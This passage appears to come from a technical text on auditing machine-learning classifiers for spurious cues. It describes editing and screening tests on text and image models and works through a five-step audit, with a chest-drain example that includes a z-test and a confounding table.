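A pattern can also fail the editing test because there are too few examples. One pattern, "always" or a similar word in the first sentence and "never" or a similar word in the second, failed for both models. Removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, but only 27 pairs of texts were usable. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. They think the models probably do not use the pattern, but the evidence is weak.

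They also tested film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Eight patterns in one set of reviews passed the screening test, but none of the 13 patterns tested in two sets passed the editing test. Reviewers use such words to express their opinions, so a core feature can pass the screening test. When an edit replaced the words but kept the opinion, the predictions hardly changed.

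Neither test can show whether a feature is spurious, so a person has to judge, as with the flowers in *Spuriosity Rankings*. On CivilComments, the edit with the largest effect removed derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava call this pattern spurious, but an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic.

The method also misses cues that a short program cannot detect, such as topic or style. When a text contained several patterns, the editor removed them together, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

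### Testing a suspected cue

An auditor can combine these ideas into a procedure with five steps:

1. Relabel a sample of records blind.
2. Compare how often the cue occurs at high and low loss.
3. Apply UNMASK's screening test.
4. Edit the cue and see whether the prediction changes.
5. Repeat the tests on new data.

Suppose the auditor suspects that a hospital's software uses chest drains to diagnose collapsed lungs. The sample for relabelling should mix high-loss and low-loss scans, and the readers should not see the recorded labels, the software's predictions or the ranking. If many high-loss labels are wrong, the auditor should correct them and recalculate the losses before looking for a cue. Having two people read each scan independently, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did for the drains, also shows which scans are hard for people.

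The second step has to treat each label separately. If the software relies on drains, it will tend to miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain and give false alarms for patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. These two patterns can cancel out when the labels are combined, as in the following invented figures.

| Correct label | Drains among high-loss scans | Drains among low-loss scans |
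|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Both | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

For the screening test, the auditor needs patients without a collapsed lung. Suppose the software wrongly predicts one in 60 of 200 patients with a drain (30%) and 40 of 400 without (10%). The test statistic is

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients, and r is the error rate for all 600 patients, 0.167. This gives z = 0.20/0.0323, or about 6.2. If drains made no difference to the error rate, a value this high would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests.

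A high z makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out others. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, and many of these patients have drains. The same 600 patients could divide as follows.

| Type of scan | Errors with a drain | Errors without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Portable | 57 of 150 (38%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Standard | 3 of 50 (6%) | 21 of 350 (6%) |
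| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

Within each type of scan, the drain makes no difference. The software may be using some other sign of a portable scan as a shortcut, or portable scans may be harder to read. An auditor can check for this when the records include the type of scan, but the scans may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

The auditor can deal with this problem more directly by removing the drain from some scans, adding one to others, and running the software again. If the type of scan caused the errors, removing the drain should make little difference. The auditor should also erase areas of the same size elsewhere in the scans, because editing itself can change a prediction. When Achara and colleagues masked random parts of chest X-rays, their transformer's accuracy fell by about six points.

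Editing is harder when the cue is not a distinct object. In the tissue images, the cue was the hospital, which can affect the colour and texture of the whole image. Masking the regions that Achara and colleagues had linked to the shortcut widened the gap between the best and worst groups by about four to ten points.

The last step is necessary because the auditor chose the cue after looking at the records. If someone tests 20 irrelevant cues and accepts any result that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, one will pass on average. Ravuru and Srivastava reduced this risk by finding patterns in one part of the data, testing them again in another, and adjusting for the number of patterns.

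Records from another hospital are a stronger test than more records from the same one. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained on CheXpert, where the gap in AUC between collapsed lungs with and without drains was 0.080. The gap was 0.156 on the NIH images, so it was not limited to the training collection. If a suspected cue shows no effect on new records, the auditor should check whether they included enough conflicting cases to detect one before ruling the cue out.
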